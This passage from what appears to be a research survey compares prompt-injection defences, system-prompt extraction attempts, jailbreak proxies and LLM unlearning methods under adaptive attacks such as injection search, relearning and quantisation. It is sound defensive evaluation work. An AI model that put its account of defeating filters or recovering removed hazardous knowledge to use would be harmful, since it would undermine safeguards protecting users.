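ProtectAI matches the three system-level defences on fully specified requests but falls far behind them on action-open requests. Its ranking against DRIFT therefore depends on what users ask for, and a benchmark made up mainly of fully specified requests could miss the difference.

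The action-open figures are imprecise because they come from 24 cases built on only four user tasks. AgentDyn has 114 such cases, and ProtectAI again does worse on them than on fully specified ones (32.5% versus 5.5%). However, the pattern disappears in AgentDyn's daily life suite, where the paper suggests the agent follows much the same steps for every type of request.

System-level defences are not immune to the problem. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the adaptive search succeeded against Progent in five of the 24 action-open cases.

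### Two adaptive studies that disagree about PIGuard

Nasr and colleagues found PIGuard more robust than ProtectAI on all four of their models. *AutoDojo* found the opposite on GPT-4o-mini. Breaking its results down by suite explains much of the disagreement:

| Study | Model | Tasks | PIGuard | ProtectAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Gemini-2.5 Pro | Slack, Travel and Workspace | 71% | 90% |
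| Nasr and colleagues | Llama-3.3 70B | Slack, Travel and Workspace | 61% | 94% |
| *AutoDojo* | GPT-4o-mini | Banking | 56.3% | 22.2% |
| *AutoDojo* | GPT-4o-mini | Slack | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| *AutoDojo* | GPT-4o-mini | Travel | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| *AutoDojo* | GPT-4o-mini | AgentDyn suites | 14.8% | 19.1% |

All of PIGuard's deficit comes from the Banking suite, which Nasr and colleagues skipped because they considered it less realistic. On Slack and Travel together, the adaptive search succeeded in 28 of 245 cases against each filter. With all five models, PIGuard had a lower ASR than ProtectAI on Slack and a higher one on Travel, though some of the gaps are tiny.

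The attackers also differed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker up to 800 queries per case and showed it the filter's confidence score. The attacker in *AutoDojo* had six rounds to find one injection for many user tasks, with no information about the filter.

However, that search's attack success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when the researchers gave it PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure. It optimised for getting past the filter and produced injections that the agent was less likely to obey.

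Neither study shows which filter is better in general. The Banking result is more relevant for a banking assistant, but for any other agent, both filters need to be tested on tasks similar to the agent's own, with the same model it will use. Both filters also stop agents from completing many ordinary tasks. On AgentDyn, an agent with ProtectAI completed only 1.7% of them.

### Smaller comparisons

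He et al. tested seven published defences on two small models, using five static attacks and six adaptive ones. On both models, PIGuard had the lowest average attack success rate of the seven under static attacks and the highest under adaptive ones. Its average rose from 3.3% to 33.8% on Qwen3-4B and from 2.5% to 18.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-4B, the adaptive figure is about the same as with no defence (32.1%).

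Eight of the 21 pairs changed order on Qwen3-4B and 11 on Llama-3.1-8B, giving taus of 0.20 and −0.05. Both are lower than any tau given above for *AutoDojo*. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the adaptive tests used only the 40 cases chosen as vulnerable, not all 420, and because some of the static gaps were negligible, such as the 0.2 points between PIGuard and MetaSecAlign on Qwen3-4B.

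The reversal between PIGuard and sandwiching is harder to dismiss. PIGuard had a much lower static attack success rate than sandwiching on Qwen3-4B (3.3% versus 17.1%), but it did worse under each of the six adaptive attacks, on both models. The choice of cases could have contributed to this, but a single lucky attack is unlikely to explain it.

The paper also introduces its own defence, RETA, which trains the model to reason about whether each action serves the user's request. RETA had the lowest average ASR under both static and adaptive attacks on both models, so if it is included in the comparison, the top-ranked defence does not change. So far, only its developers have tested it.

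MetaSecAlign had the lowest adaptive attack success rate of the seven published defences, 12.5% on Qwen3-4B and 5.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against it with a much stronger attacker. Both teams used a similar evolutionary search, but Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other team allowed up to 200 and used a model with 4 billion parameters. The target models also differed. A defence that leads under a moderate attacker may lose almost all of its lead under a stronger one.

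Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) studied direct injection in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Their attacker typed messages to a chatbot to extract three secrets from its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. It sent ten attacks per round and rewrote the most successful ones. The researchers compared nine configurations: no defence, six single defences and two combinations.

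After 25 rounds, no single defence had leaked everything. The researchers then continued until each defence leaked nearly all the secrets or reached 500 rounds. Input screening failed in round 39, security rules in the prompt in round 49, delimiters in round 84, a stated hierarchy of instructions in round 247 and sandwiching in round 277. Sandwiching also had the lowest worst-case score of the leaking defences in the short test, so at least its place in the ranking stayed the same.

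Each of the five breaking points comes from a single campaign, so they are weak evidence for ranking the defences. Even if all the defences had the same constant chance of breaking in each round, the breaking points of two campaigns would differ by a factor of seven or more about a quarter of the time. The gap between 39 and 277 rounds could therefore be luck.

The sixth defence, a filter on the chatbot's output, leaked nothing in three runs of 500 rounds. This is partly because the filter blocks any response that contains text from the system prompt, and the scoring program checks for the same kind of exact match. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a secret the model encoded or spelled out letter by letter could get past both. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells AI security testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

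### Whether system-level defences keep their lead

On AgentDojo, the four system-level defences ranked above all the others under the adaptive search on three of the five models. Across both benchmarks, 43 pairs of defences changed order. A system-level defence overtook a filter in 22 of those pairs, and a filter overtook a system-level defence in only one. Many of these changes are small, but static tests seem to underrate system-level defences compared with filters.

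Defences whose rules operate outside the model may be harder to beat, or researchers may not yet have found the right attacks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) take the second possibility seriously in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, where they call these defences "out-of-band". Nearly all the published evidence for them comes from static benchmarks. Filters and trained models also looked strong on static benchmarks before adaptive attackers defeated them.

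Adaptive studies have often left out system-level defences. Nasr et al. skipped CaMeL and similar designs because in most of the selected cases the agent commits to its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so their attack was certain to fail. He et al. also excluded these designs, arguing that a fair comparison needs tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads.

Narisetty and colleagues ran one test themselves. On the small model Qwen2.5-7B, Progent reduced the average success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. A hand-written attack designed around Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is little evidence for Progent, because an adaptive attack that does worse than static ones is probably just weak. The researchers describe the result as one small data point that does not establish their hypothesis.

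The differences between the four defences in *AutoDojo* are more informative. If their design protects them, rewriting an injection should help the attacker most where a language model still has to judge the text. DRIFT relies on a language model for this, and its ASR more than doubled on all five models. CaMeL and ROPE track where values came from, which rewording doesn't change. CaMeL's ASR moved by no more than 0.3 points on any model, and ROPE's rose by no more than 1.3.

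Design therefore seems to explain much of the resistance to reworded injections. CaMeL and ROPE might still fail against an attacker who looked for mistakes in their rules. ROPE let through 4.4% of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini, and its protection depends on its rules being strict enough. CaMeL's developers have shown that it can leak information through side channels. If a user pasted an attacker's text into a request, a system that trusts everything the user types would also trust that text.

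The search was also at a disadvantage against DRIFT and Progent. To save money, the researchers developed the injections against versions of these defences that used GPT-OSS-120B, then tested them against versions that used GPT-4o. They describe the attack success rates as a lower bound. Some of the researchers also helped develop DRIFT and ROPE, so tests by other teams would be useful.

The lead of system-level defences over filters is well supported against attackers who can only reword the text they plant, but much less certain against attackers who study the rules. The order among the four system-level defences is not settled even against attackers who can only reword. On GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT had a lower attack success rate than ROPE under the static attack and a higher one under the adaptive search, though the gap under the adaptive search was only eight cases out of 389.

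## Unlearning methods: testing whether removed knowledge comes back

The ranking of unlearning methods depends heavily on how the evaluator checks that the knowledge is gone. The method that best suppresses the knowledge under ordinary questioning may leave a model that recovers it after a little fine-tuning, or one so damaged that it can't answer much of anything. Methods often score nearly the same on standard tests, so many apparent reversals are cases where a stronger test separated methods that a weaker one could not.

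### Three families of methods

An unlearning method works with two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. Most methods fine-tune the model to reduce a weighted sum:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

A larger λ better protects the retained knowledge. Ideally, the unlearned model would match one trained from scratch without the forget set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the main approaches up to mid-2026 and concluded that none achieves this.

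*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027; first released in October 2025) is the largest matched comparison. It covers 12 methods in three families, which differ mainly in the forget loss.

Divergence-driven methods push the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones. The simplest, gradient ascent, makes the forget set less and less probable, and it often ruins the model because its loss has no lower limit. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) fixes this. Let r be the probability that the new model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO loss simplifies to:

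NPO loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

NPO's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where β is a positive constant. This factor is 1 at the start, when r is 1, and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes improbable, so the updates to the weights get smaller.

Representation misalignment methods scramble the model's internal activations on the forget set. The best known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU):

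RMU loss = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖²

Here h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer for forget-set text x, u is a random vector and c sets its size. RR, the Circuit Breakers defence from the jailbreak comparisons, also belongs to this family.

Rejection-based methods train the model to decline. The "I don't know" method (IDK) simply makes refusals more probable:

IDK loss = average of −log(probability of a refusal, given a forget-set question)

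Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer.

### What the benchmarks measure

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry to measure hazardous knowledge a model picked up in ordinary training. Each question has four options, so a model that has lost this knowledge should score about 25%.

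To run TOFU or MUSE, the evaluator fine-tunes a model on new material and then tries to remove some of it. TOFU uses questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and MUSE uses Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. The evaluator therefore knows what the model learned, but the initial fine-tuning reduces the model's general ability before any unlearning begins. Fan, Wang and colleagues chose WMDP as their main benchmark partly for this reason.

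### Asking the same question in other ways

Many benchmarks score answers with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with the correct one. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested ROUGE on 30 models trained with the TOFU forget set and 30 trained without it. In random pairs of one model from each group, ROUGE gave the higher score to the model with the knowledge in only about 79% of cases, so it can misrank models even before anyone attacks them.

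In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) replaced ROUGE with a language model that judges whether an answer is correct. This changed the ranking of methods on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. They then asked up to 15 paraphrases of each question, with and without unrelated questions and answers in front, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every version.

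The stricter test raised accuracy on the forget set by up to 43% for unlearned models. Some of this increase comes from having more tries, because accuracy also rose by 31% for the original model, which had not unlearned anything. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) similarly found that a fuller set of questions made every method look worse at both forgetting and retaining, a collapse that need not change their ranking.

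Rankings also depend on how an evaluator combines metrics. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods using ten metrics and put SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, first, but other ways of combining them gave very different orders. *BLADE* (2026) ranks SimNPO last of eight methods in a test that removes 1% of TOFU and uses a language model as the judge. The two studies compare different sets of methods, so this is not a matched reversal, but it shows that ranking first on one benchmark may mean little.

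#### From multiple choice to open answers

Fan, Wang and colleagues used each of their 12 methods to remove biosecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tuning the settings for each method. NPO and RMU were about equally effective when tested with multiple-choice questions. The researchers then had the models write out their answers and calculated an entailment score, the share of answers that a second model classified as entailing the correct one. Lower scores are better. NPO scored 0.02, RMU 0.16 and ELM, a rejection-based method, 0.38.

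NPO's score partly reflects damage to the model. On one example question, the model unlearned with NPO repeated a meaningless string, while the RMU model wrote an irrelevant phrase. RMU rearranged the model's internal scores for answer options A to D, whereas NPO pushed all four close to zero and gave the highest scores to meaningless tokens. The NPO model also did much worse than the RMU model on general tests that require written answers, such as following instructions and solving arithmetic problems.

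Taking this damage into account changes the order of the families. Divergence-driven methods are generally best at making models forget, on both multiple-choice questions and open answers. But when Fan, Wang and colleagues considered forgetting and general ability together, representation misalignment came first, rejection-based methods second and divergence-driven methods last.

### How compression reverses NPO and RMU

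Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Rounding the weights can undo small changes made by unlearning, even though it teaches the model nothing. The table shows how much knowledge two unlearned models still had on MUSE Books, according to Fan, Wang and colleagues.

| Method | Forget set, full precision (lower is better) | Forget set, 4 bits | Retain set, full precision (higher is better) | Retain set, 4 bits |
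|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 2.10 | 30.30 | 55.31 | 48.79 |
| RMU | 24.44 | 8.16 | 59.55 | 25.84 |

On forgetting alone, the ranking reverses, with NPO leading by 22 points at full precision and trailing by 22 at 4 bits. Forget-set scores at 8 bits are almost the same as at full precision, so a test that went no lower than 8 bits would have missed the reversal.

But RMU's retained knowledge falls by 57% at 4 bits, compared with 12% for NPO, so RMU's apparent win partly reflects a broken model.

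Whether the overall order reverses depends on how we combine the two scores. If we subtract the forget-set score from the retain-set score, NPO leads RMU by 53.2 to 35.1 at full precision but only by 18.5 to 17.7 at 4 bits. If we divide the forget-set score by the retain-set score, so that lower is better, NPO is ahead at full precision (4% versus 41%) but behind at 4 bits (62% versus 32%).

Neither formula is right for every user. A clearer approach is to set the minimum ability the model must keep, discard methods that fall below it, and rank the rest by how much the model forgets. With a minimum retain-set score of 45, for example, RMU would qualify at full precision but not at 4 bits.

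On WMDP, the order doesn't meaningfully change. NPO scores 28% on the hazardous questions at every precision, and RMU scores 27% at full precision and 26% at 4 bits, all close to chance. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, RMU leads NPO 60% to 46% at full precision and 56% to 46% at 4 bits. Someone who looked at both scores would choose RMU at either precision.

#### How hard the method is applied

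A method's rank can also depend on its learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. Most methods barely changed the model at a learning rate of 0.00001, but five methods, including NPO, removed far too much at 0.0001.

On one benchmark, the method that came closest to a model retrained without the forget set was different at each of the three learning rates reported. A ranking at a single learning rate may therefore reflect that setting more than the methods. Of the 234 unlearned models, 64 scored below 70% on what they were supposed to retain.

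### Relearning, unrelated fine-tuning and jailbreaks

Fan, Wang and colleagues next attacked the models they had unlearned on WMDP. In the relearning attack, they fine-tuned each model on the forget set for 100 steps, with four examples per step. They also fine-tuned the models for 250 steps on unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic and sentiment classification, to imitate what an ordinary developer might do. For jailbreaks, they left the weights unchanged and used an automated search to find text that would bring the knowledge out.

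| Test | What happened to the order |
|---|---|
| Forgetting, no attack | Divergence-driven methods generally first |
| Forgetting and general ability together | Representation misalignment first, divergence-driven methods last |
| Relearning on the forget set | Divergence-driven methods generally the most robust |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks | Can reverse, with RMU more robust than NPO on multiple-choice questions |
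| Jailbreaks | Divergence-driven methods generally ahead of representation misalignment, rejection-based methods mixed |

The three attack rows cover methods without special protection. On the larger model Qwen2.5-14B, NPO and RMU again swap places depending on the test.

An evaluator who tried only relearning would therefore tend to prefer NPO, and one who tried only unrelated fine-tuning might prefer RMU. The two tests look for different failures, so neither is a stronger version of the other. Relearning did more damage overall, but it requires an attacker who has text about the removed subject. Unrelated fine-tuning can undo unlearning by accident, so it matters even when nobody is attacking.

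The jailbreak results are closer to the relearning results than to those for unrelated fine-tuning. Fan, Wang and colleagues suggest this is because both attacks use the forget set to look for the worst case. They also suggest that divergence-driven methods may resist jailbreaks because they leave models less able to write coherent answers.

The rejection-based methods show the same problem within one family. ELM had almost no resistance to jailbreaks, while IDK+AP, which adds a term to preserve ordinary answers, lost almost nothing to them. IDK+AP also ranked above DPO for overall robustness. But choosing it for robustness would mean accepting the worst combined result of all 12 methods on forgetting and general ability.

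### Retraining on one part and testing another

Fine-tuning on the forget set is an imperfect test of removal because it would teach some of the knowledge even to a model that never had it. Dorna and colleagues therefore compare how quickly an unlearned model relearns the forget set with how quickly a model that never saw it learns the same material. Only faster learning by the unlearned model suggests that some of the knowledge remained.

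Two studies from 2024 avoided the problem by fine-tuning on data that did not contain the answers. Shankar and colleagues report that Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU-unlearned model on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of its hazardous capabilities.

Deeb and Roger designed a retraining test that works as follows:

1. Divide the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible, T (80%) and V (20%).
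2. Unlearn both parts.
3. Fine-tune the model on T only.
4. Test it on V.

The facts in T reveal little about those in V, so if accuracy on V rises sharply, the knowledge was probably still in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88% for the leading methods of the time.

Xiao and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B with 16 variants of four basic methods: gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction. Each variant has at most two of three protections against relearning: SAM, CIR and the paper's own MCU. The table gives accuracy on the removed knowledge for seven of the variants, so lower is better.

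| Method | Cybersecurity, before | Cybersecurity, after | Biology, before | Biology, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 23.9% | 57.1% | 25.9% | 66.7% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 25.9% | 31.4% |
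| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 64.0% on the biology questions. After unlearning with NPO, retraining brought both scores back to about those levels. The scores measured between unlearning and retraining did not indicate that this would happen.

The 16 variants form 120 pairs on each dataset. The third dataset, Years, asks for the dates of 20th-century events.

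| Dataset | Pairs that changed order after retraining | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 55 of 120 | 0.08 |
| WMDP biology | 37 of 120 | 0.38 |
| Years | 48 of 120 | 0.19 |

Altogether, 140 of 360 pairs (39%) changed order. (One variant, MLP Breaking + SAM, has identical figures on the cybersecurity and Years datasets, which may be a copying error. Leaving it out of both changes neither tau by more than 0.02.)

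Few of these changes, if any, are reversals in the strict sense. Xiao and colleagues chose when to stop unlearning so that each method's accuracy would be close to chance, so the methods were nearly tied before retraining. The WMDP datasets contain only 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions, so V has about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions. With so few, even the largest gap between two variants before retraining, 11.5 points, is probably noise.

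The order after retraining is more informative because it is more consistent between the two WMDP subjects (tau-b is 0.76, compared with 0.39 before retraining). The variants with CIR do best on both subjects, and most of them keep nearly all of the model's general knowledge. MLP Breaking + CIR, for example, scores 65.0% on MMLU in the cybersecurity test, compared with 65.1% for the original model.

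#### Why the rise in accuracy can mislead

Some comparisons rank methods by how much accuracy rises under attack, which favours methods that removed less knowledge to begin with. On the cybersecurity questions, RMU + CIR + MCU ends at 43.3% accuracy after the attack and MLP Breaking + CIR at 37.2%, so the attacker gets more correct answers from the first. Ranking by the rise would still make the first look more robust, because its accuracy rises by 11.6 points, compared with 17.0 for the second.

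Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also compare models with nearly equal accuracy before the attack. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking + CIR lowered post-retraining accuracy from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology.

#### A disagreement about NPO and RMU

The two main studies disagree about whether NPO or RMU resists relearning better. Fan, Wang and colleagues found that NPO and similar methods generally held up better than RMU. In the other study's retraining test, RMU's final accuracy was lower than NPO's by 2.5 points on cybersecurity and 16.9 points on biology, suggesting that RMU resisted relearning better.

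The attacks may explain the difference. Xiao and colleagues trained on T for 100 epochs (complete passes through the data) and reported the highest smoothed accuracy during training, whereas the other study stopped after 100 steps. A method that slows relearning without preventing it would look better in the shorter attack. The base models also differ, and with about 29 questions, even a gap of 17 points could be due to chance. It is therefore unclear whether NPO or RMU resists relearning better.

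### Whether protected methods keep their lead

Several teams have designed methods to resist relearning. These methods nearly always outperform others in their developers' own tests, so the useful evidence comes from attacks the developers did not use.

#### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as a small change δ to the model's weights θ. Their method uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to find weights for which the forgetting survives the worst such change:

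minimise over θ: (largest forget loss at θ + δ, for any δ of size ρ or less) + λ × retain loss at θ

At each training step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that undoes the forgetting fastest. It computes the gradient of the forget loss at that point and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

In the developers' tests on the model Zephyr-7B-beta, NPO with and without SAM both scored 26% on WMDP biology questions before any attack. The first three rows below show accuracy after the developers fine-tuned the models on a few examples from the forget set. The remaining rows show accuracy after the much longer retraining test by Xiao and colleagues. Lower accuracy is better.

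| Attack | NPO | NPO + SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 20 examples, one epoch | 43% | 30% |
| 20 examples, three epochs | 63% | 41% |
| 60 examples, one epoch | 63% | 55% |
| Retraining test, cybersecurity | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| Retraining test, biology | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| Retraining test, Years | 63.4% | 62.9% |

SAM's lead over plain NPO is large when the attacker has 20 examples, smaller with 60 and mostly gone in the retraining test. SAM leads in five of the six rows and ties in the other. By the end of the retraining test, the remaining lead matters little because most or all of the removed knowledge has returned under both methods.

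In Xiao and colleagues' results, adding SAM lowered accuracy after retraining in 14 of 18 combinations of six base methods and three datasets, although about half of those improvements were small. That is more favorable than their description of SAM's improvements as inconsistent. SAM also helped some methods more than it helped NPO. For example, it lowered RMU + CIR's accuracy after retraining on biology from 47.6% to 33.0%, but MMLU accuracy fell by 6.5 points.

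Fan, Wang and colleagues found that SAM made NPO more robust to jailbreaks and unrelated fine-tuning as well as to relearning. However, the two Fan studies share some authors, so this is not an independent test.

#### Other protections tested by outsiders

The same benchmark gives more independent evidence about two protections for RMU. TAR, which simulates tampering during training, made the model more robust but worse at tasks that need written answers. Latent adversarial training (LAT), also covered in the jailbreak comparisons, did not consistently improve on plain RMU.

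Sondej and Yang developed CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), which removes from each training update the directions that many texts share. When Xiao and colleagues tested it on RMU and MLP Breaking, it lowered accuracy after retraining in all six comparisons, by 2 to 29 points. This is some of the best evidence that a protection works when people other than its developers test it, although Xiao and colleagues followed several of Sondej and Yang's procedures, including those for filtering the questions and smoothing the scores.

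#### The minor-components method

Xiao and colleagues explain relearning by looking at the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and ordinary unlearning changes mainly those. Relearning then reverses these changes quickly. Under a simplified linear model of training, the share of the change that an attacker reverses along a given direction is:

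share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance along that direction × number of attack steps)

Here c is a constant. If an attack reverses 90% of the change along a dominant direction, it reverses only about 2% of the change along a direction with 1% as much variance. Minor component unlearning (MCU) therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the forget loss, so the training signal comes mostly from the minor ones.

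The formula also implies that a long enough attack would succeed, since 100 times as many steps would reverse 90% along the minor direction too. Xiao and colleagues reply that minor directions hold details specific to each text, so the updates from different texts cancel out and extra steps don't help. Their argument matters most against an attacker with plenty of time, but the linear model alone can't show whether it is correct.

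In the retraining test, MCU improved every method it was added to, but it did not clearly beat SAM. The two protections were each tested with the same four base methods on three datasets. Of the 12 comparisons, MCU had the lower accuracy after retraining in six and SAM in the other six, though two of SAM's wins use the possibly miscopied figures. SAM gave the best result on cybersecurity and MCU gave the best results on biology and Years, in each case combined with MLP Breaking and CIR.

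The paper also tests an adaptive attack, which fine-tunes the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU again did better than MLP Breaking + CIR, scoring 28.7% versus 35.8% on cybersecurity and 28.0% versus 31.8% on biology (lower is better). The paper calls this attacker strictly stronger than the one in the retraining test, but on cybersecurity it recovered less from both methods than retraining did. The attack is also unrealistic, because anyone who has the original model can ask it the questions directly. The paper does not test MCU's resistance to jailbreaks or quantisation.

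#### Claims that rest on the developers' own attacks

*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds matrices that delete certain directions from the model's activations, and describes the effect as irreversible. After five epochs of relearning, the resulting model scored 38.3% on the removed subject, compared with 50.6% for the best alternative. The attack used only related school science topics, not the removed material. Because the method trains only the added matrices, an attacker with access to the weights might be able to remove them instead of fine-tuning the model.

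Singh and colleagues propose JensUn, a method that replaces the forget and retain losses with a bounded measure of the distance between two probability distributions. In their tests, little or none of the removed knowledge came back after fine-tuning on other topics, fine-tuning on part of the forget set, or quantisation. Most developers try a narrower range of attacks, but Singh and colleagues chose all the attacks used against their own method.

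*BLADE* reports that its own method, also called BLADE, scored highest of eight methods on the 1% TOFU test, with 0.97 out of 1. A method called PDU came second with 0.83. Both deteriorated after one epoch of fine-tuning on the forget set.

Defences often fail much sooner in outside tests than their developers report. *TamperBench* (2026) cites a finding that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defences last only several hundred when other teams attack them. The paper covers safety protections for open-weight models in general, not only unlearning.

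## Which cheap tests predict the order under strong attack

Strong attacks take so many resources that an evaluator with ten candidate methods may be able to run them on only two or three. A proxy test takes fewer resources and helps to pick those few. For jailbreaks, directly asking for harmful content ranks models in nearly the same order as hundreds of automated attacks per request. But those attacks are generic, and there is little evidence that any proxy test predicts the order under attacks tailored to each defence. Checks that reveal a malfunctioning attack are often more useful, because they identify the scores most likely to fall sharply under a stronger one.

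### Asking for harmful content directly

In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer and colleagues compared three cheap tests with an expensive one, using 33 open-weight models and 300 harmful requests. The expensive test combines six published attacks, which together try 727 prompts per request:

- GCG (250 prompts) and AmpleGCG (200), which add machine-generated suffixes
- templates written by people (112)
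- AutoDAN (100), which evolves new prompts from such templates
- BEAST (40), which builds a suffix from words that the model finds probable
- PAIR (25), in which another model rewrites the request after each attempt

An attack on a request counts as successful if any of the 727 prompts produces a response that two judge models both flag as harmful. The experiment took more than 7 million attempts.

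Direct prompting, the simplest test, sends the request unchanged and judges a single response. Prefilling also writes the opening words of the model's answer so that it starts by agreeing. An embedding-space attack uses gradients to adjust the vectors that represent the input inside the model. This requires access to the model's weights, and the resulting vectors can't be entered as text in a chat window.

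On one H100 GPU, the six attacks take an average of 1,731 seconds per request. Direct prompting and prefilling each take about one second, and the embedding-space attack takes about five. Testing one model on all 300 requests therefore takes about six days with the six attacks and five minutes with direct prompting.

Direct prompting also predicted the order best. Across model families, its Spearman correlation was 0.94 and its tau was 0.83, compared with 0.90 and 0.73 for the next best test and 0.79 and 0.61 for the worst. Ignoring ties, the three tests ranked about 8.5%, 13.5% and 19.5% of pairs in the opposite order to the six attacks. The worst test was probably prefilling, which Beyer and colleagues describe as generally inferior to the alternatives.

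Direct prompting predicts the order of models under strong attack much better than it predicts their scores. It succeeded less than 5% of the time on most models, and the exceptions were models that the six attacks broke almost every time. A direct-prompting attack success rate (ASR) of 2% is therefore little help in estimating the ASR under strong attack. Prefilling and the embedding-space attack give better estimates, because the relationship between their ASRs and those under strong attack is closer to linear.

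A developer could also use direct prompting to choose when to stop training. Beyer and colleagues applied circuit-breaker training to Llama-3-8B-Instruct for different numbers of steps, and versions that did better on tests that need little compute generally did better under the six attacks too. They found the same with continuous adversarial training, but compared only four versions.

#### Why it needs more requests as models improve

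With fewer than 50 requests, the embedding-space attack predicted the order better than direct prompting, under which too many robust models scored zero. If the true success rate is 2%, there is a 36% chance of no successes in 50 requests, but only a 0.2% chance in 300. At a true rate of 0.1%, even 300 requests produce no successes about 74% of the time, so models with different true rates end up tied at zero.

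Telling two robust models apart takes far more requests than seeing at least one attack succeed. An evaluator needs about 1,100 separate requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true success rates of 2% and 4%, and about 12,000 for rates of 0.2% and 0.4%. Newer models may well be in the lower range, since even disguised requests succeeded less than 0.2% of the time in Franco's static tests.

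The 300 requests worked well in this study partly because the models were so different. They ranged from ordinary chat models with little resistance to models trained against jailbreaks, so many pairs were easy to order. Someone choosing among the four most robust models would have only the difficult pairs and should expect a lower tau.

#### What the six attacks leave out

Beyer and colleagues ran all six attacks with the recommended settings and did not tailor any of them to a particular defence. Wherever their results are wrong about adaptive attackers, a proxy that predicts those results perfectly would be wrong too.

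The size of the problem depends on how often the generic and adaptive attacks disagree. If the proxy and the adaptive attack put a pair of models in opposite orders, the generic attacks must agree with one of them and disagree with the other. Without ties, this gives:

|g − h| ≤ share of pairs the proxy gets wrong ≤ g + h

Here g is the share of pairs that the proxy and the generic attacks order differently, and h is the share that the generic and adaptive attacks order differently. If h is 20%, direct prompting, which has a g of 8.5%, would order between 11.5% and 28.5% of pairs differently from the adaptive attack.

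Circuit Breakers is a useful test case because the 33 models include two public versions of it. Generic attacks greatly understated its weakness to human red-teamers and adaptive attacks, but it still did better than the other two defences in Li and colleagues' matched human test. Direct prompting could therefore rank it correctly while greatly overstating its robustness.

Direct prompting is a poor way to compare filters and other guards. A perplexity filter, for example, blocks most machine-generated suffixes but would barely change the score under direct prompting. None of the 33 models had an added guard, so the high correlations apply only to differences in the models themselves.

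### Tampering with a model to predict attacks on its input

Another approach is to change the model's weights or internal activations and see how easily the unwanted behaviour returns. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this predicts how well attacks that change only the input succeed. The study used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions from each. Adding one public model brought the total to 65.

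They attacked every model in 11 ways and measured the rise in accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. Five attacks changed the input, and six tampered with the model. Tampering usually took much less compute. GCG, an input attack, needed at least 5,120 forward passes, whereas pruning, which deletes the least important weights, needed 224. Fine-tuning needed no more than 16 forward and 16 backward passes.

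The success of some kinds of tampering correlated with the success of input attacks. Models that recovered more knowledge after pruning, or after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, also tended to recover more under the best input attack. So did models that recovered more when their embeddings or a middle layer was attacked.

Fine-tuning on biology papers was more useful as an upper estimate of how much knowledge input attacks could recover. One fine-tuning attack updated all the weights, and another trained a small add-on. The better of the two recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models.

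The UK AI Security Institute provided a harder test with a private attack that the researchers who trained the models could not see. The correlations were weaker, but pruning and unrelated fine-tuning still had some predictive value. Biology fine-tuning matched or exceeded the private attack on 60 of the 65 models, so it gives a useful but not guaranteed upper estimate of that attack's results.

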